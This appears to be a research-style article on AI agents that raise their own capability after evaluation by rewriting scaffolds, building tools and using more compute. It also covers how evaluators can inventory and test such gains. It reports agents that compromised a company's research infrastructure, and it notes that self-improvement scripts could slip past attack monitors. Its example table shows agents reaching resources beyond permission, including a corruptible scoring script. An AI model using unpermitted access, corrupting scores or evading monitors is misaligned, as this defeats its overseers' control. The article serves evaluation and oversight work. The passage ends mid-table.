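# AI research agents that raise their own capability after evaluation

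## What it means for an agent to raise its own capability

An AI research agent is a system built around a language model that does research and engineering work over many steps. It reads files, writes and runs code, starts experiments and uses the results to decide what to do next. Developers test such agents before release, partly to learn whether one could do serious damage, and the results apply to the agent as the testers set it up. When later put to work, the agent may write itself new tools, rearrange its own instructions, train a smaller model to do part of its work, or run far longer than it did in the test. Any of these could make it more capable than the agent the testers measured, even if nobody retrains the underlying model.

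### Model and scaffold

The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a file or keep a record of earlier work. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that turns its text into actions. It includes prompts, tools, memory, control flow and checks.

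*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues) describes the basic loop of a language-model agent. A scaffolding program sends the model a prompt that states a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and lists the available actions. The model writes some reasoning and its next action. The program reads that text, runs the action (a shell command on a virtual machine, for instance) and adds the action and its outcome to the prompt. Then the model chooses again. The prompt is the model's only record of its progress, so even a strong model can struggle if the program loses part of that record.

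*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the weights and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent's behaviour depends on both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes scaffold parts that expand the set of actions available to a model from those, such as memory and planning modules, that get better performance from it.

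### Elicitation, evaluations and thresholds

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out the most a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that break a task into parts, give the model a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, place the model in an agent scaffold, or have several copies criticise one another. According to earlier research cited by AISI, elicitation can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. A tester who skips this work can therefore badly underestimate a model.

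Elicitation matters for safety because developers use evaluation scores to decide what precautions a system needs. They start with a harm they want to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that would make such harm a real possibility, and specifies what must happen if a system reaches it. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company must secure a system that reaches High before deploying it. In a capability evaluation, testers choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, run the agent on them and judge whether it has reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the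 next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, internal evaluations of a model called Astra, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks.

Evaluation scores are only loosely tied to capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. But Anthropic concedes that it cannot say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

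Even a perfect set of tasks would leave a gap. Write $S(\theta, \Sigma, c)$ for the score of a model with weights $\theta$ in scaffold $\Sigma$ with computing power $c$, and $L$ for the threshold. Testers establish that

$$S(\theta, \Sigma_{\text{test}}, c_{\text{test}}) < L.$$

Testers want to know whether $S(\theta, \Sigma, c) < L$ for *every* scaffold and every amount of compute that the deployed agent can reach. A score below $L$ in testing does not imply this. Good elicitation narrows the gap, because testers look for the strongest $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ they can find, but the agent keeps working after they stop looking. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model can do.

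### Self-elicitation

In the examples so far, people did the eliciting. In one case from Kinniment's team, GPT-4 was working in a Python session and never saw a value it needed because it didn't print the variable. The team added a line to the instructions telling the model to print anything it wanted to view. An agent that can read its own logs and edit its own instructions could notice the same mistake and add the same line. That would be self-elicitation, which is elicitation that an agent carries out on itself, whether or not anyone asked for it.

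Researchers have no standard term for an agent raising its own capability. Ren and colleagues, who find the field's terminology "highly fragmented", speak of scaffold improvement. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses "self-evolving", and covers systems such as Alita and Live-SWE-Agent that often write a new tool as soon as they meet something they cannot do. Definitions also differ. Ren and colleagues count only lasting changes to the weights or the scaffold as self-improvement, which excludes the notes and unfinished plans that an agent discards when a task ends. This definition is a little too narrow for judging an evaluation, because an agent that spends ten times the tested compute on one problem may solve it where the tested agent could not, even though nothing lasting about the agent has changed.

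Training a successor differs from self-elicitation because it produces a new model with new weights, which a developer can in principle recognise as new and test from scratch. Using a helper model, a second and usually smaller model that the agent trains or calls to do part of its work, counts as self-elicitation because the agent's own weights don't change. Fine-tuning (a short further round of training) is harder to classify, because a little can bring out an ability the model already has but a lot can teach it something new, and there is no agreed threshold between the two.

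Improvements by human engineers, however large, also fall outside the definition. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes the design of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three commercial coding environments, as "still largely human-driven". When a new version of one of these raises a model's score, the engineers who made it can tell the evaluators. Evaluators may get no such notice when an agent edits its own scaffold during a long job.

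Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that this is where present oversight looks in the wrong place. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop: better tools extend the reach of the same hands without making them more dexterous. Their argument starts from an agent that revises its own work in rounds. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the first draft has quality $V_0$, and round $t$ adds $\eta_t$. The gains can never sum to more than the room left,

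$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V_0,$$

so they must shrink toward zero. With frozen weights (weights that nobody changes while the agent works) the model itself sets some final ceiling of this kind. But if a rewritten scaffold opens up changes the agent could not make before, the gains need not fall off steadily on the way there. An auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed would catch retraining and miss the rewritten scaffold entirely.

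The three say themselves that the algebra is elementary. The argument depends on the assumptions that such a ceiling exists and that rewriting the scaffold can extend what a frozen model can achieve. They propose testing the second assumption by holding the model fixed and adding scaffold features one at a time, but they do not run the experiment. An evaluator also cannot use the argument to work out how far below the ceiling a given agent is, which determines whether a threshold still protects anyone.

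Ability is also distinct from permission and habit. An agent may be able to improve its scaffold when asked, but its operators may forbid it or give it no means to do so. It may also have the means but never use them until instructed. Kinniment and colleagues were testing only ability, and when a model refused a step on ethical grounds, a human overseer rewrote the refusal and let the run continue. In one phishing exercise, the overseer rewrote ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. Success under those conditions is evidence of what the agent can do, but almost no evidence of what it would do unprompted.

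### One model, two harnesses

The same model can score very differently with different scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

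Those two headline numbers come from different settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before acting. The full results allow a fairer comparison, at equal effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
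| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The gap is never smaller than 35 points, and the better harness always costs less. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,000 in the Provider Adapter, against $26,000 in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes that Astra with reasoning effort set to none in the Provider Adapter still beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The Next Web also admits there that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses.

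Memory explains the difference. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of long conversations, a step called compaction. OpenAI had found the same thing two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

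People built both harnesses. ARC Prize designed the Standard one to be minimal and the same for every provider, and the Provider Adapter relies on context-management features that OpenAI's engineers designed. The comparison is evidence that Astra had room to improve, but it is not a case of self-elicitation, because Astra did not find the better setup and an agent that can only make moves in a game cannot switch on either feature. It is also uncertain how far the size of the gap carries over to other work, since a harness that loses earlier moves will lower scores more in games that reward remembering them than in most tasks. The effect also appeared in the data-curation experiments of *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), where the same model produced only plans under a weak scaffold but valid data policies under a strong one.

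A third set of Astra runs comes closer to self-elicitation. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and it wrote board parsers, search algorithms and planners for each game. For one maze game with guards, it started with a navigation solver, added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and used another script to check its predictions against what happened. The runs show that Astra can build its own tools when it has somewhere to run code. ARC Prize gives no score for these runs, so it is unclear how much the tools helped, and it does not say whether the instructions asked for them.

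### From strongest possible agent to self-improving agent

People have worried about untested setups for about as long as they have tested language-model agents. Kinniment's report dates from 2023, when METR, now an independent evaluator, was still the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. The team built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks related to "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to earn money, acquire computing power, copy oneself to new machines and cope with setbacks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. But the team warned that these results did not set an upper limit on the risk from the underlying models, because someone could fine-tune them or build better scaffolds. It asked anyone assessing a planned training run to consider "the most powerful agents that might be created from the resulting model".

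In that list of ways to make an agent stronger, humans build the scaffolds and tools. A later passage mentions agents that "develop better scaffolding for themselves", but as something that large numbers of copies might do after spreading beyond human control. An agent doing the same during an ordinary, authorised job was not the main concern.

Auto-Enhance, a benchmark proposed in 2024, would measure how well one agent improves another. A "top-level" agent receives a "reference" agent, which may be a copy of itself, along with an existing benchmark in software engineering, security or machine-learning research. The top-level agent's score is the rise in the reference agent's result on that benchmark. In a small trial, an agent running on GPT-4o rewrote the prompts of a much smaller model that sorted research abstracts. The smaller model reached 40% and 44% accuracy with the rewritten prompts,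 compared with 0% and 24% with two human-written prompts. But the human prompts were naive, and the agent had explicit directions about which function to change, so the trial is weak evidence of what an agent would gain over a competent engineer or find without help.

By July 2026 the idea had reached working engineers. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI developers, reported wide discussion of a post by the researcher Lilian Weng about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its ability to improve itself. The post described this as happening in the harness instead of through direct changes to the weights.

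Anyone deciding whether last month's evaluation still covers this month's agent needs to know how large the agent's gains are over the best setup the evaluators tried. This net gain can be much smaller than the gross gain, which is measured from the agent's starting setup. They also need to know which files, processors, other models and hours of running time the agent can actually use to make those gains. If the gains are large and the agent has the means to make them, they need to determine whether thresholds that ignore the gains are too high.

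## Listing what the deployed agent can use and the tested one could not

To check whether an old test result still applies to a deployed agent, an evaluator can begin with a table of affordances (anything the agent's surroundings let it do or use). Each row covers one affordance and compares the test with deployment. Without this table, nobody can say which scaffolds and how much compute the deployed agent could use.

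AISI uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to the skill, knowledge and computing resources of different kinds of malicious human user. In a similar analysis of self-elicitation, evaluators would list the agent's own resources.

### Tested, permitted and reachable

Each row needs three entries. "Tested" is what the agent had during the evaluation. "Permitted" is what the operators' rules allow it to use after deployment. "Reachable" is what it could use if it tried, given the passwords, network connections and file permissions in place. If operators tell an agent to stay off a shared cluster but don't block its access, the cluster is no longer permitted but is still reachable.

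If operators permit the agent to use something the testers left out, the evaluation is out of date, and someone should repeat it with that item included. If the agent can reach something it isn't permitted to use, the operators can either block access or test the agent with it. Agents do sometimes use access they weren't given permission to use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

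Logging in with an agent's credentials and trying things is a more reliable way for an engineer to learn what the agent can reach than reading a policy document. The engineer might try writing to the tools folder or starting a job on someone else's processors. This gets harder as the number of agents grows. In an August 2026 post quoted by Gizmodo, Anthropic wrote that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional approaches to access and monitoring.

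Outsiders can do little of this without the developer's help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic has since said it will embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to an employee's. That access would let them check the reachable entries directly.

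The inventory doesn't record whether the agent improves itself without being asked. Evidence about that comes from logs of real work, and an evaluator should keep it separate from the inventory.

### Changing the scaffold and changing the weights

What an affordance is worth depends on which part of the agent it helps to change. Ren and colleagues divide self-improvement into changes to the scaffold and changes to the weights. They write a scaffold change as

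$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}_\Sigma\big(\Sigma_{1:t},\; \mathcal{E}(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t};\, \Sigma_t,\, \mathcal{C}_t)\big), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t.$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t}$ is the behaviour that the current weights and scaffold produce together, and $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of tasks the agent faces. The procedure $\mathcal{E}$ runs the agent on those tasks and collects a signal, such as a test result, a critique or a proposed edit. The update rule $\mathcal{U}_\Sigma$ then uses that signal and the history of earlier scaffolds to make a lasting change to the scaffold. The equation for a weight change has the same form, except that $\theta$ changes and $\Sigma$ stays fixed.

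Scaffold changes and weight changes both need tasks to run and a signal to learn from. A scaffold change also needs somewhere to write the new version. A weight change needs access to the weights and the hardware to train them, which an agent that calls its model over a network may not have. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster, easier to reverse and more tied to their context, whereas weight changes are slow and expensive but affect the model's behaviour across contexts.

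Some systems change both their scaffold and their weights. The system in *SIA* needs only a task description and a verifier, a procedure that checks results, to do this without further human help. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to develop the weights, the harness and the task solutions together. Training a helper model takes the same hardware as a weight change, but the finished helper joins the scaffold as another tool.

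Ren and colleagues also discuss skills, by which they mean changes to an agent's own setup that it stores and reuses. An object-level skill acts on the task, like a saved routine for gathering wood in a game. A meta-level skill acts on the agent itself, for example by writing a new tool, reorganising a prompt or patching the scaffold. Because the agent stores meta-level skills as part of its setup, it can later improve them too, and so get better at improving itself. Some of these skills make a lasting change with one use, as an installer does, and can serve other agents in other sessions. An inventory should therefore cover any skill folder that several agents share, since one agent's improvement could reach all of them.

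### What each affordance makes possible

Files that persist between tasks let an agent build on its own work. It can reuse a parser it wrote for an earlier task and consult its notes on what failed. If the testers wiped the machine after each task, they measured an agent that started each task in the same state. Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reward rose nearly fortyfold over seven runs of a business simulation from stored strategy documents and a fixed scoring rule, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

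Write access to the scaffold lets the agent change the instructions and tools it runs on. It matters which parts are writable, because an agent that can edit only its instructions can give itself better advice but cannot make the scaffold run a test before accepting an answer. In a Google experiment reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*只改一处代码，谷歌 AI 智能体优化 Harness 后任务成功率提升 8 倍*), edits to the scaffold's code raised success on software tasks from 5% to 40%, while edits confined to a file of prompt rules lowered it to 2.5%.

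More time lets an agent make more attempts and also makes longer preparation worthwhile. An agent with one hour has little reason to spend forty minutes building a better debugging tool, but with two weeks it can spend a day on one and save many times that in later work. A short test can therefore miss tool-building altogether, even in an agent that is good at it.

An agent with GPUs, the processors used to train and run most AI models, can train helper models or run models that others have published. If it can also access its own weights, it could fine-tune itself.

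An agent that can call other models can pass a difficult step to a stronger system or get a second opinion on its own output. If it can run code and call its own underlying model, it can also write a complete new scaffold in an ordinary folder and start it without changing the scaffold it is running in.

Copies of the agent can try several ideas at once or review each other's work. They shorten any search that splits into independent attempts, but they help much less when each step depends on the one before.

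Web access lets an agent use elicitation work that other people have published, including scaffolds, prompting methods and downloadable models. Unusually, this access becomes more useful over time even if the permission stays the same. A year after its evaluation, the agent can find techniques published since then, which the testers could not have tried.

### Why a score matters most

All of these help an agent produce new versions of its setup. To benefit, the agent also has to tell which version is better, so it needs a way to score them while it works, such as a test suite or benchmark.

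Researchers met this problem long before language models. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, stored its own rules of thumb as code that it could create, modify and test. Ren and colleagues repeat a 1987 criticism by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote their survey, that much of the program's success depended on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

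Schmidhuber's later design, the Gödel Machine of 2003, needs no human judge because it rewrites part of itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. Nobody knows how to prove this about a new paragraph in a prompt, so today's agents have to measure whether a change helps.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, set out the measuring approach as an optimisation problem. Their starting point is that a harness is code, so a coding agent can work on it like any other program. The agent receives the harness of a target agent, a description of the task and a budget. It runs the target on practice tasks, reads the records to see what went wrong, edits the code and tests the result, repeating this until the budget runs out. In symbols, it looks for

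$$\max_{a \in A_r} \; \mathbb{E}[\text{score}(a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_E \le B,$$

where $a$ is a version of the target agent, $A_r$ is the set of versions the rules allow, $n_E$ is the number of evaluations used and $B$ is the limit on them. The rules keep the underlying model fixed and the final test data out of reach. The expectation is there because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Without a score there is nothing to maximise, however much time or code access the agent has.

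A score must also be cheap enough to use many times. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its tasks and writes a tool that raises this to 60%. If it runs each version on $n$ separate tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates (roughly, how far chance tends to move it) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The ten-point gain is twice its standard error when $n$ is 196, which means 392 runs across both versions. With five-minute coding tasks, these take about 33 hours, or under an hour with forty copies working in parallel. With three-day research projects, judging one tool takes more than three years of agent time. An agent can accept weaker evidence when a wrong choice does little harm, but that would not reduce the number of runs nearly enough to make testing on research projects as fast as testing on coding tasks.

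Self-driven gains will probably come more easily in coding than in open-ended research, mainly because coding results are easier to check. Software often comes with tests that run in seconds. A research question may have no agreed answer, and it may take months to learn whether it was worth asking.

But much AI research can be scored. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results, which are already known. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% on this benchmark in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. Choices about training data, model design and learning methods can also be scored, by training a model and measuring it. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that searches over all three. On one benchmark,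 its redesign of a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates words in a text to each other) gained 0.97 points, against 0.34 for a human design. The researchers still supplied the purpose and the core ideas, so people had already decided where the system would search.

An evaluator therefore needs to know which parts of an agent's job produce a numerical score, how quickly they produce it, and whether raising that score would also make the agent better at the dangerous task. Asking only whether the agent does coding or research is too coarse. Where no score exists, the agent can create one, for instance by asking another model to grade its work, but how much this helps depends on how good the grader is.

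### What research deployments provide

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on the agents doing research inside their companies. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every one of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of model computation a day at the company's public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents were also starting their own subagents.

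Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company rates its work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Anthropic's model, Claude, reached AL4 for 26% of AI research and development, completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. None of the measured work reached AL5.

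These deployments supply more time, copies and computing power than most evaluations are likely to match. It is less clear how far they supply a score. OpenAI reports rising success rates on tasks whose outcome it could establish, so at least part of the work has a checkable result. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People were supplying some of the judgement that a score would otherwise provide, much as EURISKO's user did, and an agent that depends on a person to say which version is better can improve only as fast as that person replies.

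Neither OpenAI's post nor the press accounts of Anthropic's figures specify whether agents can edit their own scaffolds, which is what an evaluator would most like to know. According to Mint, every action by Anthropic's agents passes through an automated monitor before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. Monitors like these can limit what an agent can reach. But a script that an agent writes to make itself more effective looks much like the scripts it writes for its job, so a monitor designed to detect attacks could let it through.

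Restricting one agent can also make the inventory of what another agent can use outdated. In August 2026, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure environments. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. As far as OpenAI's account shows, people moved that computing power, but an agent built on one of the other models could still have had more hardware than anyone had planned for when testing it.

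### An inventory for an invented agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to improve its speech-recognition models. Testers evaluated the agent for dangerous capabilities in eight-hour sessions, but it now works on two-week projects.

| Affordance | Tested | Permitted in use | Technically reachable | Gain the difference could allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent files | Wiped after each task | Project folder kept for two weeks | A shared folder that other agents read | Tools and notes accumulate and may spread |
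| Score | Hidden from the agent | Error rate after each training run | The scoring script, with write access | The agent can compare versions, or corrupt the comparison |
| Time | 8 hours | 14 days | No enforced limit | Building tools becomes worthwhile |
| GPUs | 1 | 16 | 200, because the cluster does not enforce quotas | Training helper models |
| Other models | None | One small model | Every model on the company's network | Stronger help with difficult steps |
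| Copies | 1 | 4 | 50 | Testing many changes in parallel |
| Web | None | Approved research sites | Any site, through the software installer | Importing published scaffolds and models |
| Own scaffold | Read-only | Can edit project instructions | Can also edit the tools' code | Lasting changes to how the agent works |

The tested agent had 8 GPU-hours. The deployed agent is allowed 16 GPUs for two weeks (336 hours), or 5,376 GPU-hours, which is 672 times as much. If it used all 200 GPUs for the same period, it would have 8,400 times as much. These ratios measure resources, not the gain in capability, which could be far smaller.

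The rows matter more in combination than individually. During the test, the agent could not see a score, keep a file or edit its instructions, so it had no way to improve its setup from one task to the next, and the result does not show how well it could. Once deployed, it can do all three within the rules. A repeat test that restores only one of these abilities might show almost nothing, since a score is of little use to an agent that cannot keep the better version. The repeat test should therefore allow everything in the permitted column at once.

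The error rate in this example measures speech recognition, and a better speech model wouldn't bring the company any closer to a threshold for cyberattacks. But while improving the model, the agent might write a general tool for running experiments or finding bugs. An evaluator who dismissed the score as harmless would miss that this tool could also help with an attack.

The company can remove most of the items in the reachable column without harming the project. It can enforce its quotas, protect the scoring script and close the route through the software installer. The items in the permitted column are much harder to remove because the agent uses them to do its job. It needs the folder to keep experimental results, the GPUs to train speech models and the error rate to know whether the models are improving. Copies let it run experiments in parallel, and the web gives it access to the literature.

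The design of these systems shows the same overlap. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) lists a file system used as persistent memory, and sub-agents with background jobs, among the standard design patterns for a harness. Ursekar and colleagues built a setup for one agent to improve another, with version control, a database of scores and run records, and a fixed budget of trials. A team training speech models would want all of these for its ordinary work.

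Write access to the scaffold is the clearest exception, since an agent can study speech recognition without being able to rewrite its own tools. Making the scaffold read-only therefore hardly hinders the research, but it gives limited protection. In the example, the agent could still write a new scaffold in its project folder and run it with the small model it is allowed to call, or with a much stronger model if it can reach the rest of the company's network.

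## Testing how much an agent gains by rewriting its scaffold

Evaluators can measure how much a self-written scaffold is worth by freezing the model's weights, letting the agent rewrite its scaffold, and comparing scores before and after. Most published experiments follow roughly these steps:

1. Choose a starting scaffold.
2. Run the agent on practice tasks and keep the full logs.
3. Have the agent, or another model, work out from the logs why it failed.
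4. Have it propose changes to the scaffold's code or instructions.
5. Test each proposed version and keep the changes that pass a check.
6. Repeat from step 2 until a fixed budget runs out.
7. Score the final version on held-out tasks, which play no part in the improvement.

If the agent also retrains its weights, as SIA does, nobody can tell from the final score whether the new scaffold or the new weights produced the gain. People also set up the self-improvement loop and tell the agent to follow it, so the result measures only what the agent can do when asked.

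### Origins in coding agents

Researchers first tried this on coding agents, which can edit their own software with the same skills they use on other software. In 2025, Robeyns and colleagues reported that their Self-Improving Coding Agent had gone from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine would have required a proof that a rewrite helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs a benchmark instead, and it keeps an archive of earlier versions so the search can return to one that looked unpromising at first. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which version to build on by how well that version's descendants score, because a mediocre agent can still have high-scoring descendants. Meta's Hyperagents can edit the procedure that makes the improvements as well as the agent that does the tasks, and Meta's researchers also tried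 them outside coding.

These searches are expensive. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about $22,000. It also reports that, on 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 53.3% after 1,231 hours of search and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% after 512 hours. *HGM-Dual* (2026) criticises this family of methods for poorly directed editing. The model proposing an edit is often given only the code and logs of the version it starts from, with little information about which earlier edits worked, and it may change a part of the scaffold unrelated to the failure. Newer experiments put more effort into finding the cause of a failure before editing the scaffold.

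### Setting up the test

The starting scaffold determines which gain the test measures. Suppose the agent starts with $\Sigma_0$ and ends with $\Sigma_{\text{self}}$, and that $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the best scaffold the evaluators tried. With the same weights and compute throughout,

$$\text{gross gain} = S(\theta, \Sigma_{\text{self}}, c) - S(\theta, \Sigma_0, c),$$
$$\text{net gain} = S(\theta, \Sigma_{\text{self}}, c) - S(\theta, \Sigma_{\text{test}}, c).$$

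Starting from a minimal scaffold makes the gross gain large, because a scaffold with obvious faults is easy to improve. *HarnessCompass* (2026) deliberately starts with only a single shell command and a short prompt, so that the loop adds and measures every later part. This is a good way to learn which parts matter, but an evaluator who needs the net gain must also run $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ on the same held-out tasks.

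It makes sense to start one search from $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ and another from an almost empty scaffold. In their review of these methods, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn that a search that keeps refining one version often gets stuck, because early design choices limit later edits. A search that starts from a good scaffold could therefore end with a worse result than a search that starts from a poor one.

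Working out why the agent failed is harder than it sounds. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, point out that the logs run to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), that scores are sparse and noisy, and that it is hard to tell which edit changed the next round's results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, deal with this by sorting failures into groups. Their system gives each failed run a label with three parts,

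$$\phi = (c, q, m),$$

where $c$ is what the automatic checker finally objected to, $q$ is how the agent's behaviour contributed, and $m$ is the general habit behind it. Runs go into the same group only if all three match. For example, two runs may both end because time ran out, but one agent spent the time on a slow download and the other kept repeating a command that failed. Those need different repairs, and a label that recorded only the timeout would put them together.

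Changing the scaffold can't fix some failures. Shah and Kathrotia suggest identifying these by comparing the model's reasoning with what happened next. If the model identified the right file but the editing tool rejected its change, the scaffold is at fault. If every tool worked and the model still got the logic wrong on every attempt, a new scaffold probably won't help. They also cite experiments in which a search for better scaffolds stalled near its starting point when given only scores or short summaries, but found recurring problems when given complete logs and earlier code. An evaluator who withholds logs that the deployed agent will have may therefore underestimate the gain.

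A test of self-elicitation should have the same model do the tasks and propose the edits. Self-Harness does this, as does *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), in which one agent does both in separate sessions. Other experiments use a stronger model to propose the edits. This may matter less than one would expect, since Shah and Kathrotia review research that found that models above a modest level of competence propose edits about as good as those of the strongest models. If the deployed agent can call a stronger model, the test should allow it too.

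The same goes for the files that the agent may edit. Self-Harness confines edits to declared parts of one file, such as instructions, helper agents and a rule for interrupting unproductive runs. In each round, the agent makes several small, distinct proposals, each aimed at one kind of failure. In one stage of *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the model edits its own strategy for making improvements. An evaluator can base these limits on the inventory of what the deployed agent can write to.

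Next comes the check. Let $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ be the changes in the number of passes on the practice and held-out tasks. Self-Harness accepts an edit if

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{out}}) > 0.$$

To be accepted, an edit must help on one set of tasks and not hurt on the other. By chance, an edit with no effect will match or beat the old score slightly more than half the time on each set, so it will pass on both slightly more than a quarter of the time. About five out of twenty useless edits would be accepted. Most would do little harm, but each is accepted partly because of a lucky score on the held-out tasks, and the final held-out score includes that luck. The agent never sees those tasks, so it can't tailor its edits to them, but their scores still affect which edits are kept. An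 evaluator should keep a third set of tasks unused until the end.

The budget covers both the search and the use of the finished scaffold, and it limits how many rounds of rewriting the test can cover. A fair comparison gives the unchanged agent the same budget to spend on extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and found that rewriting the scaffold did no better than simple ways of using more compute. But on ARC-AGI-3, rewriting the scaffold for each game beat the search baseline by 80%.

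### Three models editing their own scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5, each starting with a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. The first version of their paper, from June 2026, used only Terminal-Bench 2.0. A later version added SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps where the agent does errands such as requesting a payment. They ran each task twice. The table gives the held-out results, with counts of passed attempts calculated from the published percentages.

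| Benchmark | Held-out attempts | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 42 | 40.5% to 61.9% (17 to 26) | 23.8% to 38.1% (10 to 16) | 42.9% to 57.1% (18 to 24) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 66 | 34.8% to 40.9% (23 to 27) | 18.2% to 39.4% (12 to 26) | 48.5% to 50.0% (32 to 33) |
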